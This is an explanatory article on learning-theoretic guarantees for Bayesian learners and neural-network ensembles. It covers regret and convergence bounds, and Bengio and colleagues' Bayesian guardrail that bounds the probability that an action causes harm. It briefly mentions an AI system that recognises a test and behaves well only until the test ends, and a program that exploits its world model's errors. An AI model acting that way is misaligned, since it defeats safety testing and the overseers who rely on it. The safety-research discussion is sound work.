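# Learning-theoretic guarantees for Bayesian learners and for ensembles of neural networks

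## What is being compared, and what counts as a guarantee?

A Bayesian learner keeps many hypotheses about how its data arise and weighs each one by how well it has accounted for the data so far. An ensemble of neural networks is a group of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged. Both produce a forecast and some indication of how far to trust it. Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that sets limits on the errors of such methods. Its results, often called learning-theoretic guarantees, are conditional. If the data and the learner meet certain assumptions, the error stays below a certain level.

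A forum exchange in 2024 compared the two. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, May 2024) proposed building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. The design has a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (a description of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which supplies a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Joar Skalse announced the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. A commenter, apparently the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, discussed the related research programme of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, and wrote that its Bayesian side "doesn't add much value".

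Skalse disagreed. He argued that ordinary machine learning holds only one hypothesis at a time, so it has no straightforward way to handle situations unlike its training. A Bayesian learner might generalise better in those situations, or at least make the problem detectable. The sceptic asked which prior Skalse had in mind, meaning how much probability the learner would give each hypothesis before seeing any data. With a neural-network prior (roughly, the distribution of behaviours that networks show when their weights are random), the sceptic expected a Bayesian learner to do little better than an ensemble. With some other prior, he saw no reason why engineers could not steer ordinary training towards the hypotheses it favours.

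Skalse agreed with much of this, including that a Bayesian learner with a neural-network prior should behave in the limit very much like a large ensemble. But he listed some advantages that the explicitly Bayesian method might still have. It might approximate the posterior (the weights after seeing the data) with far fewer resources than a huge ensemble would need. Learning-theoretic guarantees might be easier to prove for it, and events of very small probability, such as the execution of one particular complex plan, might be easier to reason about. Its prior might also be easier to interpret or reprogram. The sceptic thought only this last advantage useful, and doubted that it required Bayes, since an ensemble of interpretable models would provide most of the same benefit.

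The suggestion about proofs was one line in a list that Skalse wrote off the top of his head, and he called the benefits speculative until someone had a concrete algorithm to analyse. The conjecture could fail because the proofs are no easier, or because they are easier but worth little. The sceptic leaned towards the second view. Elsewhere in the thread, he pointed out that nothing guarantees a Bayesian learner's uncertainty in unfamiliar situations either, because it depends entirely on the prior.

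### Bayes' rule, with a coin

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 90% of the time. These are the two hypotheses, and each gives a probability for every possible sequence of tosses. The learner has no evidence favoring either, so it gives each a prior of 0.5. The coin then lands heads twice.

A fair coin does this with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the biased coin with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the corresponding probability of the data, which gives 0.125 and 0.405, and divides both by their sum, 0.53, so that the new weights add up to one. The biased hypothesis ends with a posterior of 0.76 and the fair one with 0.24. In symbols, for a hypothesis h and data D,

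P(h | D) = P(D | h) P(h) / P(D).

To predict the next toss, the learner averages the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. This average, called the Bayes mixture or posterior predictive, gives heads a probability of 0.764 × 0.9 + 0.236 × 0.5 = 0.81. A learner that kept only the MAP estimate, the hypothesis with the highest posterior, would predict heads with probability 0.9 and ignore the remaining uncertainty about which coin it is.

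The rule is not limited to coins. *Position* (2024), a paper that argues for Bayesian methods in large-scale AI, gives the same formula with θ, the parameters of a model, in place of h. If the model is a neural network, every possible setting of its weights is a hypothesis. P(D), which was a sum of two numbers for the coin, then becomes an integral over millions or billions of dimensions, and nobody can evaluate it exactly for a large network.

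### Networks, gradient descent and deep ensembles

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as the brightness values of a photograph, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. In a classification task, the last layer produces a probability for each possible label.

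Training usually starts from random weights. Gradient descent then calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the network's error on the training examples, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Each step is w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is the weights, L is the error, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual form in practice, computes each step from a random part of the data. Training ends with one setting of the weights, which is what Skalse meant by a single hypothesis. The sceptic objected that one network may already amount to a vast number of models in combination, and Skalse allowed that this is probably true to some extent.

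To make a deep ensemble, engineers repeat the training from several different random starting points, with the same architecture each time, and average the predictions. For M networks the ensemble gives label y for input x the probability

p(y | x) = (1/M) [p₁(y | x) + … + p_M(y | x)].

M is usually small. A commenter on *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, another forum thread, recalled that single-digit ensembles, such as four networks, were common. The formula resembles the Bayes mixture, but it weights every member equally and contains no prior or posterior. It is disputed whether gradient descent from random starts still produces something like samples from a posterior. *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* argues that ensembles come closer to the Bayesian ideal than many methods that are called Bayesian.

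Averaging the members' probabilities hides whether their predictions differ. Suppose five networks each give a label the probability 0.5. They all treat the case as a toss-up, like the flip of a coin known to be fair. Now suppose that some of the networks give 0.99 and others 0.01. The average may again be near 0.5, but the members have learned different rules that all fitted the training data. Training pushes every member towards the same predictions on the examples it covers, but away from those examples, a network's prediction can depend on its random starting weights. People therefore read disagreement as a sign that the data did not settle what the probability should be.

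In one of Skalse's examples, a network trained on photographs to distinguish types of tank learns to distinguish night from day instead, because tank type and time of day were correlated in the photographs. If one member of an ensemble had learned the shape of the vehicle and another the darkness of the sky, they would disagree about a familiar tank photographed at a different time of day than in training. If all the members had learned the darkness of the sky, they would agree and be wrong. Agreement is therefore much weaker evidence of knowledge than disagreement is of ignorance. Skalse's impression was that an ensemble of five does not help very much in practice, though he cited no experiment. The problem of shared errors applies equally to Bayesian learners, because a posterior over networks would also contain many that had learned the darkness of the sky.

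### Four kinds of guarantee

When people say that a learner "has guarantees", they may mean any of four statements, which differ as much in their assumptions as in what they guarantee.

A generalisation bound is an upper limit, holding with a stated probability, on a predictor's error on new data. It normally requires i.i.d. data, meaning examples drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The easiest case is a finished network tested on examples that were not used to train it. If it errs on 2% of 10,000 such examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true error rate below about 3.5%, with 99% confidence. The margin of 1.5 points is √(ln(1/δ)/2n), where n = 10,000 is the number of examples and δ = 0.01 is the permitted failure probability. The calculation requires no prior, and it holds whether or not the network's model of the world is correct. Bounds that rely on the training examples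 alone are harder to get, because training selected the weights to do well on those examples. Many such bounds are vacuous, meaning that they only limit the error rate to 100% or more.

The weak point is distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the system encounters in use. In Skalse's chess example from the thread, engineers could train a network to model the rules of chess, estimate a bound on the fraction of situations in which it gets the rules wrong, and then prove that a chess program cannot lose within n moves according to that model. He thought this much stronger than having people play against the program and fixing the weaknesses they find, but he conceded that the program might target the model's errors. A bound on the average error rate over random positions does not cover positions selected by an opponent or by the program itself. As a partial remedy,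 he suggested comparing the model's predictions with what happens during play and shutting the program down at the first mismatch.

Regret bounds require no assumption about where the data come from. Regret is a learner's total loss minus that of the best hypothesis in its class. The usual loss is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to what happened. A forecast of 0.9 for heads has a loss of 0.11 if heads comes up and 2.30 if tails does (in natural logarithms), so confident mistakes lead to large losses. In the coin example, the mixture gave the first head a probability of 0.70 and the second 0.757, for a total loss of 0.63. The biased hypothesis would have had a loss of 0.21, so the regret so far is 0.42. For this learner, regret can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69, for any sequence of tosses of any length.

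That guarantee is unusually strong, but it is relative to the hypotheses in the class. If they all predict badly, the learner may predict about as badly and still satisfy the bound. The bound also limits the total loss without specifying when the loss occurs, and the timing may matter most to someone worried about one disastrous error.

Convergence of the posterior to the truth is a guarantee about the learner's beliefs. The weight on the true hypothesis approaches one as data accumulate. This requires realizability, the assumption that the process that generates the data is one of the hypotheses and has non-zero prior weight. In the example above, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time would violate this assumption, a failure called misspecification. It must also be possible to tell the hypotheses apart using the data.

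How quickly they do so depends on the KL divergence, the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true. If the coin is biased, predicting with the fair hypothesis adds an average of 0.37 to the log loss per toss. If the coin is fair, predicting with the biased hypothesis adds 0.51, so the measure is not symmetric. Over 20 tosses of the biased coin, the expected gap is about 7.4. With 18 heads and 2 tails, the odds in favour of the biased hypothesis reach roughly 1,570 to 1. If the two hypotheses had been 50% and 51% heads, 20 tosses would barely have distinguished them.

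A bound on the probability of harm is the guarantee closest to what safety researchers want. For a given situation, proposed action and definition of harm, it sets an upper limit on the probability that the action leads to that harm. A guardrail could then block any action whose limit is too high. This guarantee requires more assumptions than the others. In the Bayesian version, the true hypothesis must have some prior weight, someone must define harm so that each hypothesis assigns it a probability, and the system must be able to compute or closely approximate the posterior.

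In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio asks whether neural networks could learn to estimate the necessary probabilities well enough to yield quantitative guarantees of this sort. He is hopeful because such estimates can converge to the true Bayesian posterior as computing power grows, without unlimited data. This is different from the posterior converging to the truth. More computing can remove the error in calculating the posterior, but not the uncertainty that remains given the evidence. After two heads, for example, the exact posterior for the biased coin is 0.76, and only more tosses can raise it.

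A forum post on *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent*, the paper behind Bengio's article, describes the ambition as closer to "a safety case involving proofs" than to "a formal proof of safety". A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, like those engineers make for aircraft or reactors. A theorem can support one step of such an argument, but we need separate reasons to believe that the truth is among the hypotheses and that the computed posterior is close to the exact one.

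## What can be proved about a Bayesian learner's predictions?

In the coin example, the Bayes mixture's regret could not exceed ln 2, however the coin landed. A few lines of algebra prove this bound, and most proofs about Bayesian prediction start with the same algebra.

### The regret bound

Write h(x) for the probability that a hypothesis h gives to a whole sequence of observations x, and w_h for the prior weight of h. The mixture m gives the sequence the weighted average

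m(x) = Σ w_h h(x),

with one term for each hypothesis. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

m(x) ≥ w_h h(x).

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, calls this property dominance. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns it into a statement about loss:

−ln m(x) ≤ −ln h(x) + ln(1/w_h).

The left side is the learner's total log loss, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its observations, each given the ones before it, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. For the two heads, the mixture's successive forecasts of 0.70 and 0.757 multiply to 0.53, the P(D) that appeared in Bayes' rule. So the learner's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in the class, including whichever turns out to be best, by at most ln(1/w_h).

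The bound on regret grows slowly with the number of hypotheses. With a million equally weighted hypotheses, the regret is at most 13.8 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural). Doubling the number of hypotheses raises the bound by only 0.69 nats.

The derivation assumes nothing about x, so the bound holds even if an adversary who knows the learner's prior chooses every observation. Kakade and Ng emphasise this in *Online Bounds for Bayesian Algorithms*, which focuses on models with continuous parameters. For those models, the argument above gives only an infinite bound, because a continuous prior assigns zero weight to each exact parameter setting and ln(1/0) is infinite.

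They get around this by comparing the mixture with a small cloud of settings instead of a single one. For any distribution Q over the hypotheses, they show that

loss of the mixture ≤ average loss under Q + KL(Q ‖ prior).

Now let Q be a narrow bell curve centred on the best setting, θ*. A narrower curve predicts more nearly as well as θ* itself, but has a larger KL divergence from the prior. Kakade and Ng choose the width that balances the two costs. They do this for generalised linear models, which base each prediction on a weighted sum of the inputs (logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, is one). With a bell-shaped prior of variance 1 and inputs scaled to length at most 1, logistic regression with n parameters has a regret over T predictions of at most

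½‖θ*‖² + (n/2) ln(1 + T/n).

Suppose there are 10 parameters, the squared length of θ* is 10, and the learner makes a million predictions. The bound is about 63 nats in total, or 0.00006 per prediction. With a billion parameters and the same million predictions, the logarithmic term alone is about half a nat per prediction. A forecaster who always answered 50% would lose 0.69 nats per prediction, so the guarantee is of little use here. *Worst-Case Bounds for Gaussian Process Models* (Kakade, Seeger and Foster, 2005) proves related bounds for priors over functions, which have infinitely many parameters.

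Separate work on prediction with expert advice has produced similar results without referring to hypotheses. A forecaster combines the recommendations of several experts and shifts weight towards those with better records, without assuming that any expert is right. Kakade and Ng credit Freund and colleagues, who work in this tradition, with a very similar lemma for finite classes in 1997. Kakade and Ng also note that under log loss the usual way of reweighting experts is sometimes identical to Bayes' rule.

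For other kinds of loss, such as a count of mistakes, Hutter points out that the expert-advice bounds still hold for any sequence, whereas his bounds for the Bayesian learner hold only on average and only if the truth is in the class. In *Online Prediction* (2004), he derived an expert-advice bound that he thought challenged the best known Bayesian one. Both bounds grow with the square root of the product of loss and complexity. So anyone who mainly wants a guarantee against arbitrary data has no special reason to prefer Bayes, at least outside log loss.

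### When the truth is in the class

Realizability turns this relative guarantee into an absolute one. Suppose some hypothesis μ in the class, with prior weight w, generates the data. Put μ in place of h in the regret bound and average over all the sequences that μ might produce. The expected extra loss of the mixture is then a KL divergence, and it splits into one KL divergence for each prediction:

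expected sum of KL(μ's forecast ‖ mixture's forecast) ≤ ln(1/w).

The right side does not depend on T, so the total is finite even if the learner predicts forever, and the mixture's forecasts must therefore approach the true probabilities. Ray Solomonoff proved this type of result in 1978 for computable processes, and *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extended it to any finite set of symbols and to general classes of hypotheses. Each observation may depend on the entire history, as long as μ describes that dependence correctly, so the data need not be i.i.d.

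Suppose w = 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Solomonoff proposed treating computer programs as hypotheses and halving a program's prior weight for every extra bit of length. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) use the same kind of prior in an example in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Under such a prior, a weight of 2⁻²⁰ corresponds roughly to a program 20 bits long.

The learner's total expected KL divergence from the truth is then at most 20 × ln 2 ≈ 13.86 nats. We can turn this into a bound on the number of bad forecasts using total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two forecasts give to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is at least twice the square of this distance. A forecast whose distance from the truth is more than 0.1 therefore adds at least 0.02 nats to the total, so the expected number of such forecasts is at most 13.86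 / 0.02 = 693.

Some unlucky runs can have far more bad forecasts than the average. Markov's inequality, the crudest way to account for this, limits the number to 69,300 with 99% probability. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) cites a sharper inequality that uses a different distance to measure the errors and lowers the limit to about 2,300.

Twenty bits is a very short program, though. If the shortest correct hypothesis took a megabyte to write down, the same calculation would give 5.5 million nats and up to 277 million bad forecasts. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes convergence as fast in practice "as long as the sequence is not too complex", and we don't know whether many real processes meet that condition.

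With continuous parameters, the total error is no longer finite. Under some smoothness conditions, Hutter gives a bound that grows as (d/2) ln n for d parameters and n observations, so the average error per observation still goes to zero, at a rate of roughly (ln n)/n.

People usually want forecasts in order to make decisions, and good forecasts lead to good decisions in a sense that Hutter makes precise. Suppose that each decision has a loss between 0 and 1, and compare the learner with an ideal decision-maker who knows μ. If the ideal has total expected loss L over some period, and D is the total KL divergence, the learner's extra expected loss is at most

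D + √(4LD + D²).

With D = 13.9 and L = 1,000, that is about 250. If the ideal makes no mistakes, the learner's total expected loss is less than 28, however long it runs. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* also shows that error bounds of this form are tight in some cases. No other predictor can do at least as well as the mixture under every hypothesis in the class and strictly better under one of them. Another predictor may still do much better under the true hypothesis by favouring it from the start.

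### Averaging all the hypotheses or picking the best one

The MAP estimate is easier to use than the Bayesian average because it needs only one hypothesis at prediction time. In a realizable problem it also ends up making the right predictions, but it may take exponentially longer than the average to do so.

Suppose a learner starts with 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, each of which predicts a definite sequence of zeros and ones, and one of which is correct. If the learner predicts by weighted majority, it makes at most 10 mistakes. Each time it is wrong, hypotheses with at least half of the remaining weight were also wrong, and Bayes' rule eliminates them. After ten mistakes, at most 1/1,024 of the original weight is left. That is the correct hypothesis's own share, so it is the only one remaining and the learner makes no more mistakes.

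A learner that follows the MAP estimate can make 1,023 mistakes on a problem of the same size. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) gives the construction. The true sequence is all ones. The first false hypothesis predicts a zero immediately, the next predicts a single one followed by zeros, the next two ones followed by zeros, and so on. At every step, all the remaining hypotheses have the same posterior weight, and only one of them predicts a zero. If the MAP learner breaks ties in favour of that one, it makes a mistake, eliminates only that hypothesis, and makes the same mistake at the next step.

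The same thing could happen without bad luck in breaking ties if we gave slightly more prior weight to the hypotheses that fail sooner. A majority vote of the surviving hypotheses predicts a one at nearly every step, because only one in hundreds disagrees. The vote can be wrong at most once on this sequence, when a single false hypothesis remains and the vote is tied.

Poland and Hutter measure error by the squared difference between forecast and true probability, added up over all steps. If w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis, the expected total is at most ln(1/w) for the mixture and at most 21/w for a MAP learner. With w = 2⁻²⁰, these bounds are 13.9 and about 22 million. They prove that the MAP bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if the hypotheses are just coins with different biases.

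In the coin case, the MAP learner's error is spread over an enormous number of steps and shrinks steadily, which Poland and Hutter call tolerable in practice. Under some conditions on the class and the prior, the gap between the two methods is much smaller. The exponential gap therefore shows what can go wrong when a learner predicts with a single hypothesis, but it doesn't estimate what usually happens.

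Poland and Hutter point out that training a neural network with a penalty against overfitting, and then predicting with the result alone, is in the abstract a search for a MAP estimate. This gives some mathematical content to Skalse's complaint that ordinary training keeps only one hypothesis. The analogy may not fit real training well, because the theorems assume that the learner finds the true maximum and recomputes it after every observation.

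Kakade and Ng found a smaller penalty for using MAP in logistic regression. The leading term in their bound for the mixture is the loss of the best parameter setting, and in their bound for MAP it is four times that loss. For linear regression with squared error, they construct data on which the MAP learner's regret grows in proportion to the number of predictions. They explain that people use MAP anyway because finding the MAP estimate in logistic regression is an easy optimisation problem, whereas exact averaging involves an intractable integral, as it does for networks.

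### Does the posterior settle on the truth?

These results concern predictions. A learner's forecasts can become perfect without the learner identifying the true hypothesis.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent* contains a counterexample. The first observation is a one with probability 0.1, say, under the true hypothesis and with certainty under a false rival. Under both hypotheses, every later observation is a fair coin flip. Suppose the learner starts with equal weights and the first observation is a one. The posterior of the true hypothesis drops to about 0.09, and no later observation can change it. The learner's forecasts are exactly right from then on, even though it still gives the false hypothesis a probability of about 0.91.

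With i.i.d. data this can't happen, because every observation tests the same difference between the hypotheses. The same paper states the result for a countable class, one whose members can be listed one after another, as computer programs can. If the hypotheses are all distinct and the true one has positive prior weight, then with probability 1 its posterior converges to 1, and after finitely many observations it becomes the MAP estimate and remains so.

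The proof uses a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. It treats the true hypothesis as a random draw from the learner's own prior, and the data as generated from that hypothesis. From the learner's point of view, its posterior probability for any claim is then a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A learner that expected to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must converge. Since infinite i.i.d. data reveals the distribution it came from, the limit must be 1 for the true hypothesis and 0 for the others.

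Doob's conclusion holds for all true hypotheses except, possibly, a set to which the prior gives probability zero. In a countable class, a hypothesis with positive prior probability can't belong to that set, so the posterior must converge if that hypothesis is true.

The theorem does not specify how many observations are enough. If a coin is fair and the only rival hypothesis is that it lands heads 51% of the time, each toss provides 0.0002 nats of evidence on average, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 23,000 tosses. This delay barely affects the forecasts, because a learner that can't separate the two hypotheses is off by at most one percentage point.

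Doob's exception becomes a real problem in an uncountable class. Under a smooth prior on the bias of a coin, every exact bias has probability zero, so the theorem by itself doesn't rule out failure at any particular one. It shows only that a learner that believes its prior is certain that it will find the truth. For models with finitely many parameters, other results give guarantees at particular parameter values. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that, under regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a bell curve around the true parameters, with a width that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

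With infinitely many parameters, the posterior can converge to the wrong distribution. David Freedman showed this in 1963 for i.i.d. whole-number data. In his example, the true probabilities fall by a quarter from each number to the next. Although the prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of this true distribution, the posterior converges to one in which the probabilities fall by three quarters at each step.

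The explanation is that a neighbourhood of the truth can include hypotheses that rule out numbers that can occur. For example, a hypothesis can match the true probability of every number to within a millionth and still give probability zero to all numbers above 50. Once a 51 is observed, Bayes' rule eliminates that hypothesis permanently. If all the prior's weight near the truth is on such hypotheses, the data will eliminate them one after another, and the weight will shift to the remaining hypotheses, which may be far from the truth.

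Freedman and Persi Diaconis published more natural examples in 1986. In these, a statistician estimates the centre of a symmetric distribution without knowing its shape, using a prior over centres and a prior over shapes. The unknown shape makes the problem infinite-dimensional. Both priors look reasonable, but for some true shapes the posterior never settles on the true centre.

Lorraine Schwartz had found conditions in 1965 that exclude such failures. For every ε > 0, the prior must give positive weight to the set of hypotheses whose KL divergence from the truth is less than ε. There must also be tests of the truth against the hypotheses outside a neighbourhood of it, with error rates that go to zero. The posterior then concentrates in that neighbourhood. A hypothesis that gives probability zero to something that can happen has infinite KL divergence from the truth, so it doesn't count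 towards the required weight.

The inequality of Kakade and Ng shows that the KL condition also leads to good predictions. Suppose that hypotheses with a combined prior weight of 0.001 each lose, on average, at most 0.01 nats more per observation than the truth does. If Q is the prior restricted to those hypotheses, the mixture's expected extra loss is at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, plus 0.01 nats per observation. The bound depends on how much prior weight lies on hypotheses that predict almost as well as the truth, so it holds even if the exact truth has weight zero.

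It is unclear how much the counterexamples matter for digital systems. A computer stores each parameter with finitely many digits, so its hypotheses form a finite class, and Hutter argues that countable classes are large enough for both philosophical and computational purposes. In a finite class, Freedman's failure cannot occur for any hypothesis with positive weight. But a network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. If the prior gives them equal weight and only one is correct, ln(1/w) is about 11 billion nats. The real figure could be far smaller, because many settings produce the same predictions and their weights add up. Still, even where Freedman's failure is impossible, the bound may be too large to use.

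### When the errors come, and how much they cost

A learner can make all of its permitted error on a single step, long after it seems to have settled. Suppose a machine outputs a million ones and then switches to zeros. The learner gives this hypothesis a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰ and gives the rest to its only other hypothesis, that the machine outputs ones forever.

For the first million steps, both hypotheses predict the same thing, so the learner's weights do not change, and its forecasts are almost perfect. At the next step, it gives the actual outcome a probability of about one in a million. It loses 13.9 nats, which is the entire loss that the regret bound allows over all steps, and it makes no more errors after that. The first million forecasts were therefore not evidence that the learner had used up its mistakes.

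For deterministic sequences there is a partial answer. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* notes that the probability assigned to the correct symbol is within 1/t of 1 at all but a vanishing fraction of steps t. The switch in the example is one of the exceptions. In the general case, Poland and Hutter warn that the bound on the total error doesn't imply a rate of decline, since errors may rise again after falling.

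I.i.d. data rule out a switch at a fixed time, but a rare input can have the same effect. If two hypotheses disagree only about a kind of case that occurs once in a million examples, the learner has no evidence about such cases until one arrives.

The bounds also don't account for how much harm an error does. Hutter's decision bound requires losses between 0 and 1, so if one possible outcome is a disaster, we have to set its loss at 1 and scale everything else down. Compared with an ideal predictor that incurs no loss, a learner with D = 13.9 could then have an expected loss equivalent to up to 27.7 disasters. That would be an excellent result for a weather forecaster who makes millions of predictions, but not reassuring if a single disaster would be irrecoverable. Hutter also assumes that the learner's decisions don't influence what happens next, so a mistake can't affect later steps.

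In the switching example, the posterior contained the warning all along, but on a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million, so it had almost no effect on the average prediction. Attempts to bound the probability of harm therefore start from the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible, instead of the average over all hypotheses.

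## Can a Bayesian learner bound the risk that an action does harm?

Suppose ten hypotheses fit the data equally well. Nine of them give a proposed action a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, and the tenth gives it 50%. The Bayes mixture averages these to 5.1%. A safety check that blocks actions only when this average exceeds 10% will allow the action, even though the real risk is 50% if the tenth hypothesis is true.

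*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent* (Bengio, Michael Cohen, Nikolay Malkin and four co-authors, Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, July 2025) illustrates the problem with a committee of wise people. Every member has a theory that fits the data, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. An equal vote can go wrong when the correct member is in the minority. The committee's highest estimate of harm is a safe upper limit, because it can't be lower than the correct member's estimate. In practice some hypotheses are more plausible than others, and the paper's theorems concern how implausible a hypothesis must become before the learner can safely ignore it.

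If the ten hypotheses are equally likely, the average, 5.1%, is the right figure for placing bets or weighing the risk of harm against the benefits. The highest estimate is useful to someone who wants an upper limit that holds whichever of the ten is true.

The paper treats harm as a yes-or-no event, and its guardrail blocks an action if the upper bound on the probability of harm exceeds a threshold C. Developers need a process that produces data about harm, but they do not have to write down a safety rule. The paper leaves the design of that process to future work. Bengio contrasts these case-by-case checks with ordinary safety testing, which covers only the situations that testers try. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

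### The bound for i.i.d. data

For i.i.d. data, the guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's posterior weight by the probability of harm it predicts. It then uses the harm probability predicted by the hypothesis with the largest product as an upper bound. The paper proves that, with probability 1, there is a finite number of observations after which this bound is at least as high as the true harm probability.

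The proof is short. With i.i.d. data and a countable class of hypotheses, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis eventually becomes and stays the highest. After that, if another hypothesis has a larger product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm, it must predict a higher probability of harm than the true hypothesis does, because its weight is smaller.

Before that point, the limit can be badly wrong. Suppose the true hypothesis has weight 0.05 and predicts harm with probability 90%, while its only rival has weight 0.95 and predicts 5%. Multiplying each weight by its harm probability gives 0.045 for the truth and 0.0475 for the rival, so the guardrail sets the limit at the rival's 5%. If the weight of the truth rises to 0.06, the products become 0.054 and 0.047, and the limit rises to 90%.

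N depends on the unknown truth and on the data, so the learner can't tell whether it has made enough observations. By the time the proof applies, the truth is also the MAP estimate, so the learner could get the exact harm probability from that one hypothesis. The rule is most useful earlier, when it is more cautious than the MAP estimate, but the theorem provides no guarantee at that stage. In the example, the limit became correct while the truth still had only 6% of the weight, but this won't always happen.

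An agent's data are rarely i.i.d. anyway, because its actions affect what it observes next.

### Why the truth rarely loses much weight

Without i.i.d. data, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis may never approach one, but it is unlikely to fall to a small fraction of its prior weight. The proof tracks W, the inverse of this posterior weight. W is large when the learner has nearly ruled out the true hypothesis.

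The coin is either fair or lands heads 90% of the time, with equal priors. If it is biased, W starts at 1/0.5 = 2. Heads would raise the posterior probability of the true hypothesis to 0.643 and lower W to 1.556. Tails would lower that probability to 0.167 and raise W to 6. The expected value of W after the toss is 0.9 × 1.556 + 0.1 × 6 = 2, the same as before.

This is not specific to coins. When the learner observes z, Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior of the truth by μ(z)/m(z), where μ(z) is the probability that the true hypothesis gave to z and m(z) is the probability that the mixture gave to it. W is therefore multiplied by m(z)/μ(z). Averaging over the outcomes that can occur under the truth gives

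E[next W] = W Σ μ(z) · m(z)/μ(z) = W Σ m(z) ≤ W,

because the mixture's probabilities add up to at most one. A quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value is a supermartingale. Doob's argument for i.i.d. data averaged over the learner's own beliefs about which hypothesis is true. Here the average is over data from one fixed truth, so there is no exceptional set of truths to worry about.

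Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a supermartingale is unlikely ever to grow by a large factor if it can't go below zero. The paper explains this with a share whose price is a supermartingale, so nobody can expect to profit by holding it. An investor buys at the starting price and sells if the price ever reaches 100 times that level. If the chance of this were above 1%, the strategy would make money on average, which is impossible, so the chance is at most 1%.

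Applied to W, with δ in place of 1%, Ville's inequality gives a floor:

with probability at least 1 − δ, posterior of the truth ≥ δ × prior of the truth, at all times.

In the coin example, there is a 99% chance that the true hypothesis's posterior probability never drops below 0.005. The bound holds even if each observation depends on everything that came before, including the learner's own actions.

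In general, the floor can't be much higher. In the earlier example where a learner's forecasts became perfect though it never found the truth, one misleading observation permanently reduced the true hypothesis's weight. If that observation has probability δ and the true hypothesis has a small prior weight, its posterior weight ends up only slightly above δ times its prior weight.

*Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) traces this part of the argument to Ville, to Abraham Wald in 1945 and to Herbert Robbins in 1970. Statisticians use it to construct confidence sequences. A confidence sequence is a set of hypotheses that is updated after every observation and, with a stated probability, contains the truth at all times. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) builds these sets from ratios of likelihoods. *Confidence sequences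 for sampling without replacement* (2020) uses the prior weight of a hypothesis divided by its posterior weight, which for the true hypothesis is W times a constant.

We can also state the floor in terms of log loss. The posterior of a hypothesis falls below δ times its prior exactly when its total log loss exceeds the mixture's by more than ln(1/δ), which is 4.6 nats for δ = 0.01. There is at most a 1% chance that the true hypothesis's loss ever exceeds the mixture's by this much.

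### The set of leading hypotheses

The simplest way to turn the floor into a limit on harm is to correct for the weight that the truth might have lost. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action,

true harm probability ≤ largest value of (posterior × harm probability) / (δ × prior of the truth).

The divisor is so small that this limit is often useless. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the divisor is about 0.00001. A single hypothesis with a posterior of 0.001 that predicts a 1% chance of harm would then push the limit above 100%.

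The paper's stronger result uses the posterior only to decide which hypotheses to consult. The learner ranks the hypotheses from highest to lowest posterior weight. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. For example, if the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04 and α is 0.1, the learner keeps the first two, since 0.6/0.6 = 1 and 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.33, and drops the last two, since 0.06/0.96 = 0.0625 and 0.04/1 = 0.04. The remaining hypotheses form the leading set, which is finite for any α above zero.

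The totals never exceed one, so every hypothesis with a posterior of at least α is in the leading set. If α is less than δ times the prior of the truth, the floor keeps the truth's posterior above α with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the truth is always in the set, so the highest harm probability predicted by any member is at least the true one. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had proved a similar result about the set itself in their 2022 paper on imitation.

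The harm bound holds for all actions and all times at once, unlike a bound on average error. If the truth is in the leading set and the guardrail computes that set and the harm probabilities exactly, an agent can't find an action that passes the guardrail and has a true risk above the limit.

But choosing α requires knowing how small the prior weight of the true hypothesis might be. If all 1,024 hypotheses have equal weight, that weight is 1/1,024, so for δ = 0.01, α must be below 0.01/1,024, or about 0.00001. If the true hypothesis is a 20-bit program under a prior that halves with each added bit, α must be below about 0.00000001. Nobody knows the length of the shortest correct program for a real environment, so in practice the guarantee would hold only if the true hypothesis is no more complex than some chosen limit.

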